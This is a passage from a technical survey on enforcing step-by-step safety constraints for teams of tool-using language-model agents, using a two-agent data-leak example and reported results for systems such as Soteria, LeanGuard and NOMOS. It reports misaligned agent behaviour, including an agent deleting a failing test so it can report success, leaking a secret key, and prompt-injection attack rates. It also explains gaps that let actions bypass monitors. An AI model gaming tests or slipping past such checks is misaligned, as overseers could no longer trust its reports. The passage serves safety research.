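*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) models teams of language models in nearly these terms. Each agent acts on its own observations and history, sending a message counts as part of an action, and the environment combines all responses into a joint action. Adding the constraint h(x) ≤ 0 at every step of this model gives the state-wise problem.

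### Why the history belongs in the state

B's call to send the workspace is the same whether or not the workspace contains customer records. A check that receives only the call must return the same result in both cases, so it either allows the leak or blocks a harmless send.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, give the example of a single agent repairing a failed software deployment. Its list of permitted actions includes selecting an unreviewed version of the program, recording a review, and directing live traffic to the selected version. Doing all three in that order is safe, but skipping the review is not, even though the final call is identical.

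The state can be a summary of the agent's past rather than the whole transcript. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) records the most sensitive data an agent has accessed, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. These have five, four and three possible values respectively, giving 60 states. The paper then groups the states into five risk levels, which loses some relevant history. A model using the last two levels predicted the next one correctly 81.6% of the time, compared with 75.3% for a model using only the current level.

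For a team, a separate summary for each agent is not enough. B never opens the customer records, so its own summary shows no access to sensitive data even when it leaks them. *ChainCaps* (2026) attaches permissions to the data instead. Each piece of data has a set of permitted destinations, and combined data may go only where every part may go. When A copies the records, the workspace's permitted destinations become

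$$\{\text{colleagues, partner}\}\cap\{\text{colleagues}\}=\{\text{colleagues}\}.$$

ChainCaps can now block B's send without identifying who copied the records. This works only for explicit data flows that pass through ChainCaps, and only if the tool descriptions are correct.

What the partner already knows can matter too. In the test set-up of *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), one agent has a table linking customer numbers to names, and another has a table linking the same numbers to products. Neither table is sensitive alone, but anyone who obtains both can work out who bought what. Preventing this requires the state to record what each outsider has already received.

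### What each check permits and earns

Suppose first that the run has one step and both agents act at once. The copy may finish before the send, so the pair (copy, send) is unsafe.

| Check | Permitted pairs (A, B) | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Central check | (wait, wait), (copy, wait), (wait, send) | 3 |
| Each act must be safe whatever the other agent does | (wait, wait) | 0 |
| Factored mask that gives A the choice | (wait, wait), (copy, wait) | 3 |
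| Factored mask that gives B the choice | (wait, wait), (wait, send) | 2 |
| Contract in which B promises not to send | (wait, wait), (copy, wait) | 3 |

This example has the same structure as the two-agent example from Adalat and colleagues, but different rewards. In both, the contract permits the same action pairs as the better mask, but the team can choose the contract based on reward.

With more steps, the team can earn 5. B sends the workspace while it is still free of customer records, and A copies them in afterwards, so the partner has only the earlier version. A central check that knows the contents of the workspace permits this. A contract can permit it too, if A promises not to copy until B has sent the workspace, and B promises to send it only once:

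$$(\neg\text{copy}\;\mathsf W\;\text{sent})\;\wedge\;\Box(\text{sent}\Rightarrow\neg\text{send}).$$

Here "sent" means that B sent the workspace at an earlier step. The operator W ("weak until") forbids copying until B has sent the workspace, or forever if B never does. A's mask can change only if A can find out that B has sent it.

Software has to remove the forbidden calls from the agent's options or refuse to run them, because a promise the agent writes in a message guarantees nothing. Zhu and Wang likewise give no authority to an agent's own description of its goals.

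If software checks both calls before it runs either one, the calls may together leak the data. The send passes because the workspace is clean, and the copy passes because B hasn't sent anything. The formal results for *Agenra* (2026), a policy language with a verified checker, assume that calls are handled one at a time. Handling A's and B's calls in turn prevents the leak, but the reward then depends on who goes first. If A copies first, the check blocks the send and the team earns 3. If B sends first, the team earns 5. The check allows B to send first, but the agents still have to learn to act in that order.

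### A leak that nobody can stop

Now suppose a service outside the agents' control will send the workspace to the partner at 18:00, and neither agent can remove records once A has copied them. The last two columns show the lowest constraint-value V that any joint policy can still achieve.

| Time | Event | h | Lowest V if nobody can cancel the send | Lowest V if B can cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
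| 16:00 | the workspace is clean | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 17:00 | A copies the records | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 18:00 | the service sends the workspace | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If nobody can cancel the send, the leak is unavoidable from 17:00, even though the partner has not yet received anything it shouldn't. The robots 3 m apart in the corridor were in the same situation. In this case, the contract in which B promises not to send fails certification, because B's promise does not bind the service. The team can still earn 5 if B sends the clean workspace at 16:00 and A copies the records after 18:00.

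Predicting the result of one call is not enough to prevent the leak. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts the state after a proposed call and blocks the call if that state breaks the policy. If the policy forbids only the partner's having customer records, the monitor permits the copy at 17:00, and at 18:00 there is no agent call to block. The policy would also have to forbid states that make a leak unavoidable, which somebody must identify first.

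Permissions are part of the state for the same reason. If B can cancel the send, the team is still safe at 17:00. If an administrator withdraws B's permission at 17:30, the leak becomes unavoidable even though no data has moved. While B has the permission, it can promise to cancel the send by 17:59 if the workspace contains records. That promise can be part of a contract because it has a deadline.

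Dhodapkar and Pishori use the term "point of no return" in a weaker sense, for a state from which a violation follows within five steps with an estimated probability above 85%. The estimate describes how the tested agents usually behaved. In such a state, blocking the last email could still prevent a leak, but it can't stop the service at 18:00.

### Published formulations

The formulation closest to a state-wise constraint comes from Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*. They replace the transcript with a short list of yes-or-no facts and sort tool calls into a finite number of types. One type, HALT, hands control to a human. A shield D(s) lists the permitted types in each state s. The highest possible probability of harm within k calls is then

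$$V_k(s)=\max_{a\in D(s)}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{k-1}(s'),$$

where V is 1 in unsafe states and 0 after a safe stop. Baheri and Wei estimate the probabilities P from logs and assume the worst values that are consistent with the data. The shield keeps the result below a chosen limit, so it limits the share of runs that ever become unsafe. A limit of zero would give the state-wise constraint for runs of that length.

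The maximum covers every way of choosing permitted calls, so the company can replace the language model without recomputing the bound. Two agents act as a single controller if their calls pass through one filter in turn, so the bound should hold for them too. But the theorem assumes that stopping is always safe, and halting both agents at 17:00 does not stop the scheduled send. A designer could fix this by counting the state at 17:00 as already unsafe.

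Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, treat tool use as a game between one agent and its environment. They translate a company's written procedures into temporal logic, and each position in the game records what the rest of the run must still satisfy. A call is unsafe if it breaks a rule at once or makes a later violation unavoidable, so the game can catch the problem at 17:00 if the model includes the scheduled send. The rules also keep track of arguments. In a travel-booking example, checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. In the same style, the rule for the workspace w is

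$$\Box\big(\text{copied}(w)\Rightarrow\Box\,\neg\text{sent}(w,\text{partner})\big).$$

Applying this game to A alone, with B as part of the environment, would reduce reward. The environment may make any move, so B might send the workspace at any time after A copies the records. A could therefore never copy the records while B can send.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, use a numerical safety margin and learn which states still allow the agent to stay safe. They also learn a fallback policy that replaces unsafe actions, because refusing to act can itself cause harm, as in their example of an agent steering a car towards an obstacle. In the workspace, refusing to act after A has copied the records would let the leak happen, so B's fallback action is to cancel the scheduled send, if it can.

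*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) maximises the share of authorised tasks that an agent completes while keeping the expected share of unsafe runs below ε. This is a cost budget, which is weaker than a state-wise constraint. However, the paper's definition of a safe next action is stricter in one respect, because the agent must still be able to complete the task afterwards. If the task is to copy the records and send the workspace, copying first is not safe by this definition, even though it doesn't yet cause a leak.

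*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that two agents may be able to reach a forbidden outcome together even if neither can reach it alone. The proof uses a deliberately minimal example in which two abilities jointly enable a third. A and B fit this pattern. In Spera's model, however, abilities never disappear once acquired, so it can't represent the fact that sending before copying is safe. Spera also found that 42.6% of 900 recorded multi-tool runs contained steps that depended on several earlier ones at once, although most of these dependencies need not be dangerous.

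These works support separate parts of the mapping, mostly for a single agent. The rewards calculated for A and B come from applying Adalat and colleagues' theory to tool calls, which their six simulated tasks did not include.

### Which assumptions carry over

The methods in the earlier sections make different demands:

| Methods | Finite model | Numerical h | Training with violations | Known effects of actions |
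|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets with Lagrange multipliers | no | no | yes | no |
| Shields and contracts | yes | no | no | yes |
| MADAC, DGPPO and Def-MARL | no | yes | yes | no |
| HMM | no | yes | no | yes |
| SafeDiSTL | no | yes | yes | yes, with gradients |

SafeDiSTL and HMM fit this setting worst, because a choice between sending a file and waiting has no derivative, and HMM's controller needs actions that enter the dynamics linearly.

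A finite model is practical if a few facts determine safety. Two yes-or-no facts, whether the workspace contains records and whether the partner has received them, give at most four states. But recording which of ten outsiders has seen which of ten files takes 100 such facts, which give more than 10³⁰ possible states. Labeling the data, as ChainCaps does, avoids listing these states, but checking the labels on each call does not account for a send scheduled for later.

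The number of agents may also change during a run. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) extends the usual model to agents that can create others, and cites a system that reportedly coordinates up to 300 sub-agents. Copying an existing promise to each new agent can be unsafe. Suppose B creates a helper that also promises to send the workspace only once. If B sends it, A copies the records, and the helper then sends it again, the data leak even though each agent has kept its promise.

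The effects of tool calls are in some ways easier to know than a drone's dynamics, because copying a file normally does exactly what its documentation describes. Baheri and Wei's method needs no data to estimate the result of a call when only one is possible, but it needs a lot when the result is uncertain. Suppose there are 100 combinations of state and call type, each with two possible results, and the bound must hold with 95% confidence. If 1,000 logged calls of one type never caused a leak, their formula still gives an upper bound of about 6.4% on the probability of a leak per call. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 4.1 million calls of that type. The designer must also list every possible result in advance, and the guarantee is invalid if any are missing.

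Descriptions of tools may be wrong as well. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets providers include hints about whether a tool only reads data or can destroy it. The standard warns against relying on these hints unless their source is trustworthy. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, compared reversibility ratings derived from such hints with their own draft ratings and found that the two differed for 118 of 481 tools. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, propose requiring labels for what a tool can do, how confidential its data is and how far to trust its output. Even correct labels don't help with actions that bypass the monitor. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that checks based on past calls work only if the monitor observes those calls. If an employee puts customer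 records into the workspace by hand, the monitor may still treat the workspace as free of them.

Some constraints have a numerical h. Pandya and colleagues consider a shopping assistant that must keep a bank balance above the user's monthly living costs, so h is the living costs minus the balance. With costs of $2,000 and a balance of $2,400, h is −400, and a purchase of $300 raises it to −100. The data leak has no similar measure of how close it is. If V can only be −1 or 1, DGPPO's barrier condition acts as a shield and forbids any call that makes a leak unavoidable. A neural network could still learn V from examples, but h would not rise as a leak got closer.

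Agents that violate the constraint during training need a simulated environment where leaks do no harm. Pandya and colleagues trained their guardrails in simulated driving and shopping tasks. The simulation must include the details that make tool calls unsafe in practice. For example, agents can't learn that copying at 17:00 is dangerous if the simulation omits the scheduled send.

Repeated training also requires resetting the environment after each run, which is easy in a simulation but may be impossible with real accounts. In Waghmare and Sufi's draft ratings, 115 of 536 tools are in the least reversible class, which includes deliberately sending content to outsiders. These ratings are uncertain, since a reviewer using AI assistance agreed with only 75 of the 148 ratings compared. Whatever the exact count, h stays at 1 once the partner has read the records, so a safety policy like MADAC's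 can prevent a leak but can't bring the team back to a safe state afterwards.

Some steps before the leak are reversible. *CoAgent* (2026) describes tools that, before making a change, save what they need to undo it. Irreversible calls, such as external emails and payments, must wait until all agents ahead in a fixed order have committed their work. If A comes first in that order, B's send must wait until A has copied the records, and a safety check must then block the send, so the team earns 3. If B comes first, it can send the clean workspace and the team can earn 5.

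Undoing one agent's change can also destroy another's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's file experiments, restoring a saved copy brought back the original contents but erased edits that someone else had made in the meantime. Merging the versions kept those edits when they were in separate paragraphs, but did not resolve overlapping edits. If B has edited the workspace since A copied the records, restoring the old version would therefore remove B's edits along with the records.

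## Checking and training tool-using agents: existing systems and their results

The rules for agents A and B were easy to write because only copying and sending mattered. For a real agent, somebody first has to work out what could go wrong. Doshi and colleagues do this with System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from aviation and other high-risk fields for finding harm that arises when parts interact, even if each part works as intended.

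One example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. It has tools for listing events, changing an event and sending an email. When a medical appointment clashes with a work meeting, the agent moves the meeting and emails the colleagues involved, but the email reveals the appointment.

The analysis starts with the people affected. It asks what each of them values, what loss they could suffer, and what the agent would have to do to cause it. The user values privacy, and the other attendees value prompt news of changes. This leads to two rules:

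1. An email must leave out anything that is private to people other than its recipient. Event details are private to the attendees, and information derived from private data is at least as private.
2. After each change to an event, the agent must immediately send one email to every attendee.

The privacy rule restricts the flow of data, and the notification rule restricts the order of calls. A program outside the agent would intercept every call and could block it, require it, allow it or ask the user.

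The two rules can conflict. The agent has to list events to find a clash, but listing them puts all their details into the language model's context, and a strict version of the privacy rule then forbids any email. Once the agent changes an event, the other rule requires its next call to be an email, so no call satisfies both. A shield with enough lookahead would block the change, and the agent could never resolve a clash. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

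Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in Alloy, a program that checks every possible run of a model up to a fixed length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found a leak. With the rules and the confirmation steps, it found none, and the agent could still move an event and tell the participants. The guarantee therefore covers only runs up to that length, in a model whose labels are correct. People still have to analyse the hazards, write the rules, label the tools and data, and decide unclear cases. Doshi and colleagues have not yet built the program that would intercept calls, so they have no results on how many tasks an agent would complete.

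### Violations and completed tasks with and without a check

Three systems from late 2026 check tool calls while an agent works. Their main test is τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telecom company and must follow a written policy.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines checking with planning. The agent first writes a plan in a small programming language, and a verifier checks that every path through the plan obeys the rules and can't get stuck. For example, it rejects a plan that cancels a reservation without checking whether the customer has already taken one of the flights. During the run, a monitor checks each call. If it blocks one, the agent can look for another route in the plan.

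In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) write the rules in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They prove that their program allows a tool call exactly when the formal rules do. If the program lacks information it needs, it blocks the call. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) use a language model to extract rules from a written policy, but check calls against those rules without using a language model.

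| System and test | Violations, no check | Violations, with check | Tasks completed, no check | Tasks completed, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soteria, airline, Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 64.0% | 88.0% |
| Soteria, long tasks with files and documents, Claude Opus 4.6 | 34 | 0 | 30.2% | 18.6% |
| LeanGuard, τ²-bench, five Qwen models | at least 33 | 0 | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| LeanGuard, attacks in seven applications, five Qwen models | 57.9% of direct attacks succeed | 5.9% | 53.1% | 12.5% |
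| NOMOS, attacks on a banking agent | 46.5% of attacks succeed | 0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |

The completion figures in the two rows on attacks come from runs without an attack. In the first two rows, the figures without a check include tasks that the agent completed while breaking a rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) calls the share of tasks completed without breaking a rule the safe success rate. Soteria raises this rate from 52.0% to 88.0% on the airline tasks and from 11.6% to 18.6% on the long tasks.

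The zero violation counts for Soteria and for LeanGuard on τ²-bench show that the monitoring program works, but not that its rules capture the company's policy. The same rules decide which calls to block and which calls count as violations, so a working monitor must score zero. While auditing their results, He and colleagues also corrected some rules and added others.

NOMOS provides a stricter test on τ²-bench because Yu and colleagues count violations with a separate reference version of the policy. On the airline tasks, violations fell from 234 of 353 state-changing calls (66.3%) to 3 of 116 (2.6%). On the retail tasks, they fell from 188 of 611 (30.8%) to 40 of 582 (6.9%). The airline agent made far fewer state-changing calls under the check, but the number that obeyed the policy barely fell, from 119 to 113.

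Violation rates depend heavily on the interpretation of the policy. The unchecked airline agent's rate is 66.3%, but it drops to 36.8% under a more permissive reading of when customers must confirm a change.

### Why a check can raise or lower completion

Blocking a tool call can help an agent finish its task. If an airline agent cancels the wrong reservation, it may be unable to undo the mistake, and then the task fails even if every later call is correct. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Yu et al., 2026) reports that blocking calls with four hand-written checks raised GPT-4o mini's success on airline tasks from 29.6% to 42.0%.

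Planning also helps in Soteria. With Gemini 3 Flash, the agent completed 52% of the airline tasks without help and 62% with a verified plan, with or without the monitor. With the plan alone, it completed only 38% without a violation, and adding the monitor raised this by 24 percentage points to 62%. The experiments don't include Soteria's monitor without a plan. The closest comparison is AgentSpec, another rule-based monitor. With AgentSpec, the agent completed 50% of the tasks, and 36% without a violation.

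A plan can also include required actions that a monitor can't enforce by blocking calls. For example, one rule in the file tasks requires the agent to read each file back after writing it. Soteria checks that every successful path through the plan includes this step, and checks again when the agent tries to finish.

The explanation given with a refusal also affects how agents perform. Agents completed 68.9% of tasks when LeanGuard told them only that it had not carried out a call, and 70.9% when it also named the broken rule and gave a hint. The second figure is not significantly different from the 72.7% completed without a check. Agents that received hints also made fewer blocked calls (719 instead of 983).

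LeanGuard can sometimes correct a call it has refused. Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call, such as a refund to the wrong payment method. For 88 of them, LeanGuard found a small change to the call and proved that the rules allow the corrected call, typically in 2 milliseconds. The agents never received these corrections, so their effect on task completion is unknown.

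Overly restrictive rules reduce task completion the most. In the attack tests, LeanGuard let agents read data but not change anything, so most legitimate tasks that required a change failed, and completion across all applications fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Telecom tasks rarely required changes, and their completion stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The overall drop in completion therefore comes mainly from the permissions in this test, not from checking calls.

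The banking agent shows the same problem on a smaller scale. One NOMOS rule allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or paid before. This stops an attacker from inserting a new account number, but it also blocks payment of a legitimate bill if the recipient's account number appears only there.

Checks on tool calls don't cover harmful text that an agent writes to the user. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that a benchmark counted 69 attacks as successful in 4,745 runs under one policy. In 46 of them, the harm was only in the agent's text. The other 23 were attempts to make forbidden calls, which the benchmark counts as successful even if the monitor blocks them.

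### When the rules themselves are wrong

Rules that a language model extracts from a policy can make an agent useless. In one extraction by Yu and colleagues, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so the agent could never start. Another rule required the customer's approval even to look up a flight's status.

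NOMOS checks for such defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their inputs. It repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% for the shop. It then tests the remaining rules on old conversations to find any that would have blocked legitimate work. During development, this test exposed a rule that blocked 95.9% of the calls it covered in successful runs.

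Neither test can show that a rule is missing or too weak. In LeanGuard's tests, a language model acting as a judge still found policy violations in 6.5% of the runs with checks and hints, compared with 9.7% of the runs without a check. An audit showed that some of these verdicts were wrong and others concerned requirements missing from the formal rules.

A language model can judge each call directly, which avoids translating the policy, but some violations then get through. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), agents without the policy made forbidden calls in more than 98% of the runs designed to provoke them. With the policy in its instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 14.8%. A separate model trained to judge calls reduced this to 8.2%.

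### SMALL: learning a cost from a written rule

Written rules can also guide training. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) introduced SMALL in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*. It turns a sentence such as "avoid the blue circles" into a cost for teams of simulated robots or cars, so designers don't have to write a numerical cost for every rule.

A language model first shortens the rule. A hand-written program describes each agent's surroundings in words, for instance "hazard 3 m to the north". An encoder network turns both texts into lists of numbers, so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. A second language model judges whether the agent is breaking the rule. The cost for agent i is

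$$\hat c_i=v_i\,\max\{0,\,s_i\},$$

where vᵢ is 1 if the model detects a violation and 0 otherwise, and sᵢ measures how closely the description matches the rule. A detected violation with a score of 0.6 costs 0.6. If the model detects no violation, the cost is 0 whatever the score. The agents then learn with HAPPO or MAPPO and a Lagrange multiplier on the predicted cost.

The table shows results for two simulated four-legged robots that had to reach goals among obstacles. Wang and colleagues counted the true violations separately and never used them in training.

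| Training method | Reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| HAPPO, with the rule as an input but no penalty | 12.5 | 22.4 |
| SMALL with HAPPO | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| SMALL with random numbers instead of the encoded rule | 13.9 | 34.5 |
| SMALL without the description program | 7.9 | 9.6 |
| SMALL without the yes-or-no judgement | 5.1 | 4.8 |

SMALL reduced violations by about three quarters and reward by 7%. The results are averages over three training runs, and the reward difference is smaller than their reported spread. The paper's reward formula for this task can't produce a positive number, so the reward scale is unclear. In the driving tasks, where five cars had to follow rules from the UK Highway Code, reward fell by 10–15% in some cases.

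Replacing the rule with random numbers made the robots less safe, so SMALL uses the rule's meaning. Removing the yes-or-no judgement made the robots too cautious, because the program penalised them for situations that merely resembled the rule. None of the baselines learned from a hand-written cost, so the experiments don't measure how much safety or reward a team loses by learning the cost from language.

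Agents trained on a learned cost learn to avoid predicted violations rather than real ones, so the cost is not a hard constraint. Suppose two routes to a goal both cross a hazard for ten steps. On the first route, the model scores each violation 0.6, so the predicted cost is 6. On the second, the description is worded differently and the model misses every violation, so the predicted cost is 0. Training then favours the second route, even though it is just as unsafe.

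SMALL could still allow unsafe actions even if its predictions were perfect, because it limits only the expected total cost and has no component that blocks an unsafe action. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it offers no formal guarantee and suggest combining it with shields or barrier functions.

### Training language models under safety costs

Several recent studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to train language models to behave safely. GRPO samples several runs of the same task and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

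*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) bases half of the reward on compliance with explicit rules about tool calls, such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation". A run's compliance is 1 minus the weighted share of rules it breaks. A correct answer and similarity to a reference run each make up a quarter of the reward.

Training Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 300 examples with artificial arithmetic tools raised its average compliance from 0.562 to 0.775 and its accuracy from 13.4% to 57.2% on the full benchmark of 360 tasks. It also improved on types of task that were not in the training examples.

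The reward still lets a correct answer make up for a broken rule. Suppose two runs are equally similar to the reference run, so we can ignore the similarity term when comparing them. The first obeys every rule but gives a wrong answer, which gets a tenth of the answer credit, so it earns 0.5 + 0.025 = 0.525. The second breaks rules that carry 10% of the total weight but gives the right answer, so it earns 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70, and training favours it.

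Elkoussy and Perez also used the rules to intervene during runs of seven larger models. When the program blocked a call and warned the agent, but let it repeat the call, compliance rose for five models. When the program ended the run after three violations of the same rule, three models had lower compliance than under either of the other settings, because they had no chance to recover.

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) trains agents to decide when to check for danger, when to act and when to refuse. It combines the training goals into one reward for the whole run.

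*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) uses Lagrange multipliers to train a simulated family doctor. The environment limits the doctor to a list of admissible actions, but safety also depends on choices within that list, such as whether to refer a patient to a specialist. The agent's rate of missed referrals was 83.6% with ordinary GRPO and still 82.1% with the safety penalty. The designers capped the safety multiplier at 6 to keep training stable, so the penalty can't keep rising if violations continue. They state that the method gives no formal safety guarantee.

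A multiplier can also move in the wrong direction when the costs are learned. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Suppose the budget allows harmful answers in 5% of cases and the true rate is 3%, but the program that scores answers gives an average score of 8%. The multiplier then keeps rising even though the model is within budget. If the true rate is 10% and the average score is 4%, the multiplier falls towards zero.

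Han also found that standard GRPO can cancel the multiplier's effect. GRPO divides each run's score by the spread of scores in its group. If all runs earn the same reward and differ only in cost, doubling the multiplier doubles both the score differences and their spread, so the update stays the same. Han's version corrects the average cost and keeps the multiplier's effect on the update.

None of these methods enforces a safety constraint at every step, and each trains a single model acting alone. SMALL trains several agents together, but they are robots and cars, and its safety constraint is a budget rather than a limit at every step. The belief-conditioned method from the previous section is for teams of language models but has no safety constraint.

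### Constraints that weaken as work passes between agents

A team can also break a rule because the rule never reaches the agent that needs it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this constraint drift and describe five ways it can happen, using a team of programming agents as an example:

- An agent summarises "do not delete files outside this folder" as "clean up irrelevant files".
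- An agent with permission to read a setting delegates the work, and the next agent changes the setting.
- An agent puts a secret key into a message to a colleague.
- The log records that an agent deleted a file, but not who authorised it.
- An agent deletes a failing test so that it can report success.

The proposed remedy is to store each rule outside the agents' conversations, with a version number, a scope and a digital signature. Before any critical action, a program checks the current rules, the agent's permissions and where the data would go. This guarantees safety only if every critical action passes through the program and the program correctly predicts that action's effects.

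Li and colleagues tested part of the idea on 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a benchmark for privacy leaks in teams of agents. The table shows the share of runs with a leak in each place.

| Check | Final answer | Messages between agents | Shared memory | Anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.9% |
| Final answer only | 2.9% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 68.8% |
| Every message, memory entry and answer | 2.9% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 5.7% |

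The filter appears to solve most of the problem when only the final answers are considered. But the experiment edits old recordings, so it doesn't show whether agents could still finish their work without the removed information, or whether they would find another way to pass it on. It also doesn't test delegation or the deletion of inconvenient tests.

For training, Li and colleagues propose to compare runs on usefulness only if they satisfy the constraints. A run τ with usefulness U(τ) would receive the learning signal

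$$A(\tau)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{U(\tau)-\mu}{\sigma+\delta} & \text{if the run is admissible,}\\[2mm] -\lambda\displaystyle\sum_j\max\{0,\epsilon_j-m_j(\tau)\} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and spread of usefulness among the admissible runs, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each mⱼ measures how well the run preserved one kind of constraint, and εⱼ is the required level. Under this rule, a programming agent couldn't make up for a deleted test with a better program. DGPPO separates reward from safety in a similar way, but for each transition rather than for the whole run.

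Li and colleagues have not trained agents this way. They only compared fixed filtering policies on the recordings, and they counted a run as admissible if it exposed at most 2% of forbidden information. Because the test allowed this tolerance, it did not impose a state-wise constraint.

### When no agent takes responsibility for the whole

Even if every agent knows the safety goal, each may assume that another agent is responsible for it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

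No program could meet both the safety and cost goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, and a program had to catch at least 27 of those cases. At $4,000 per treated patient and $500 per discharged one, treating only 27 patients would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, which exceeds the cost goal. The task therefore measures how agents weigh safety against cost, not whether they obey a hard limit.

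Teams chose less safe programs than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams, and with Opus 4.7 it was 36 points lower. With Sonnet 4.6, the share differed by only about 1 point. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so a small gap on one task doesn't predict a small gap on another.

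Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the estimated gain in sepsis cases caught, compared with the original team. The last column shows how much of that gain disappears after controlling for whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

| Change | Gain in cases caught | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
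| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 points (not significant) | 74% |
| Safety specification written by the manager | 15.2 points | 6% |
| One programmer as safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Specification and safety lead | 31.8 points | 62% |

The specification alone helped modestly, and its effect varied across models. It seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts, but it didn't make them more likely to test the whole program. The safety lead had authority to change any file, which directly addressed the lack of responsibility. Combining the two was the most reliable change in both tasks, although it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 in the news task.

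Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried dedicated reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other, and manager reviews. They also told reviewers in some teams to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these closed the gap in the sepsis task.

The evidence that teams fail because nobody takes responsibility is strongest for sepsis. In the news task, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The behaviours were labelled in the transcripts by a language model that had been given each run's result beforehand. The results could have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations.

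In a third task, teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically questionable clients. With Opus 4.1, an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above a single agent's, and adding a safety specification raised it further.
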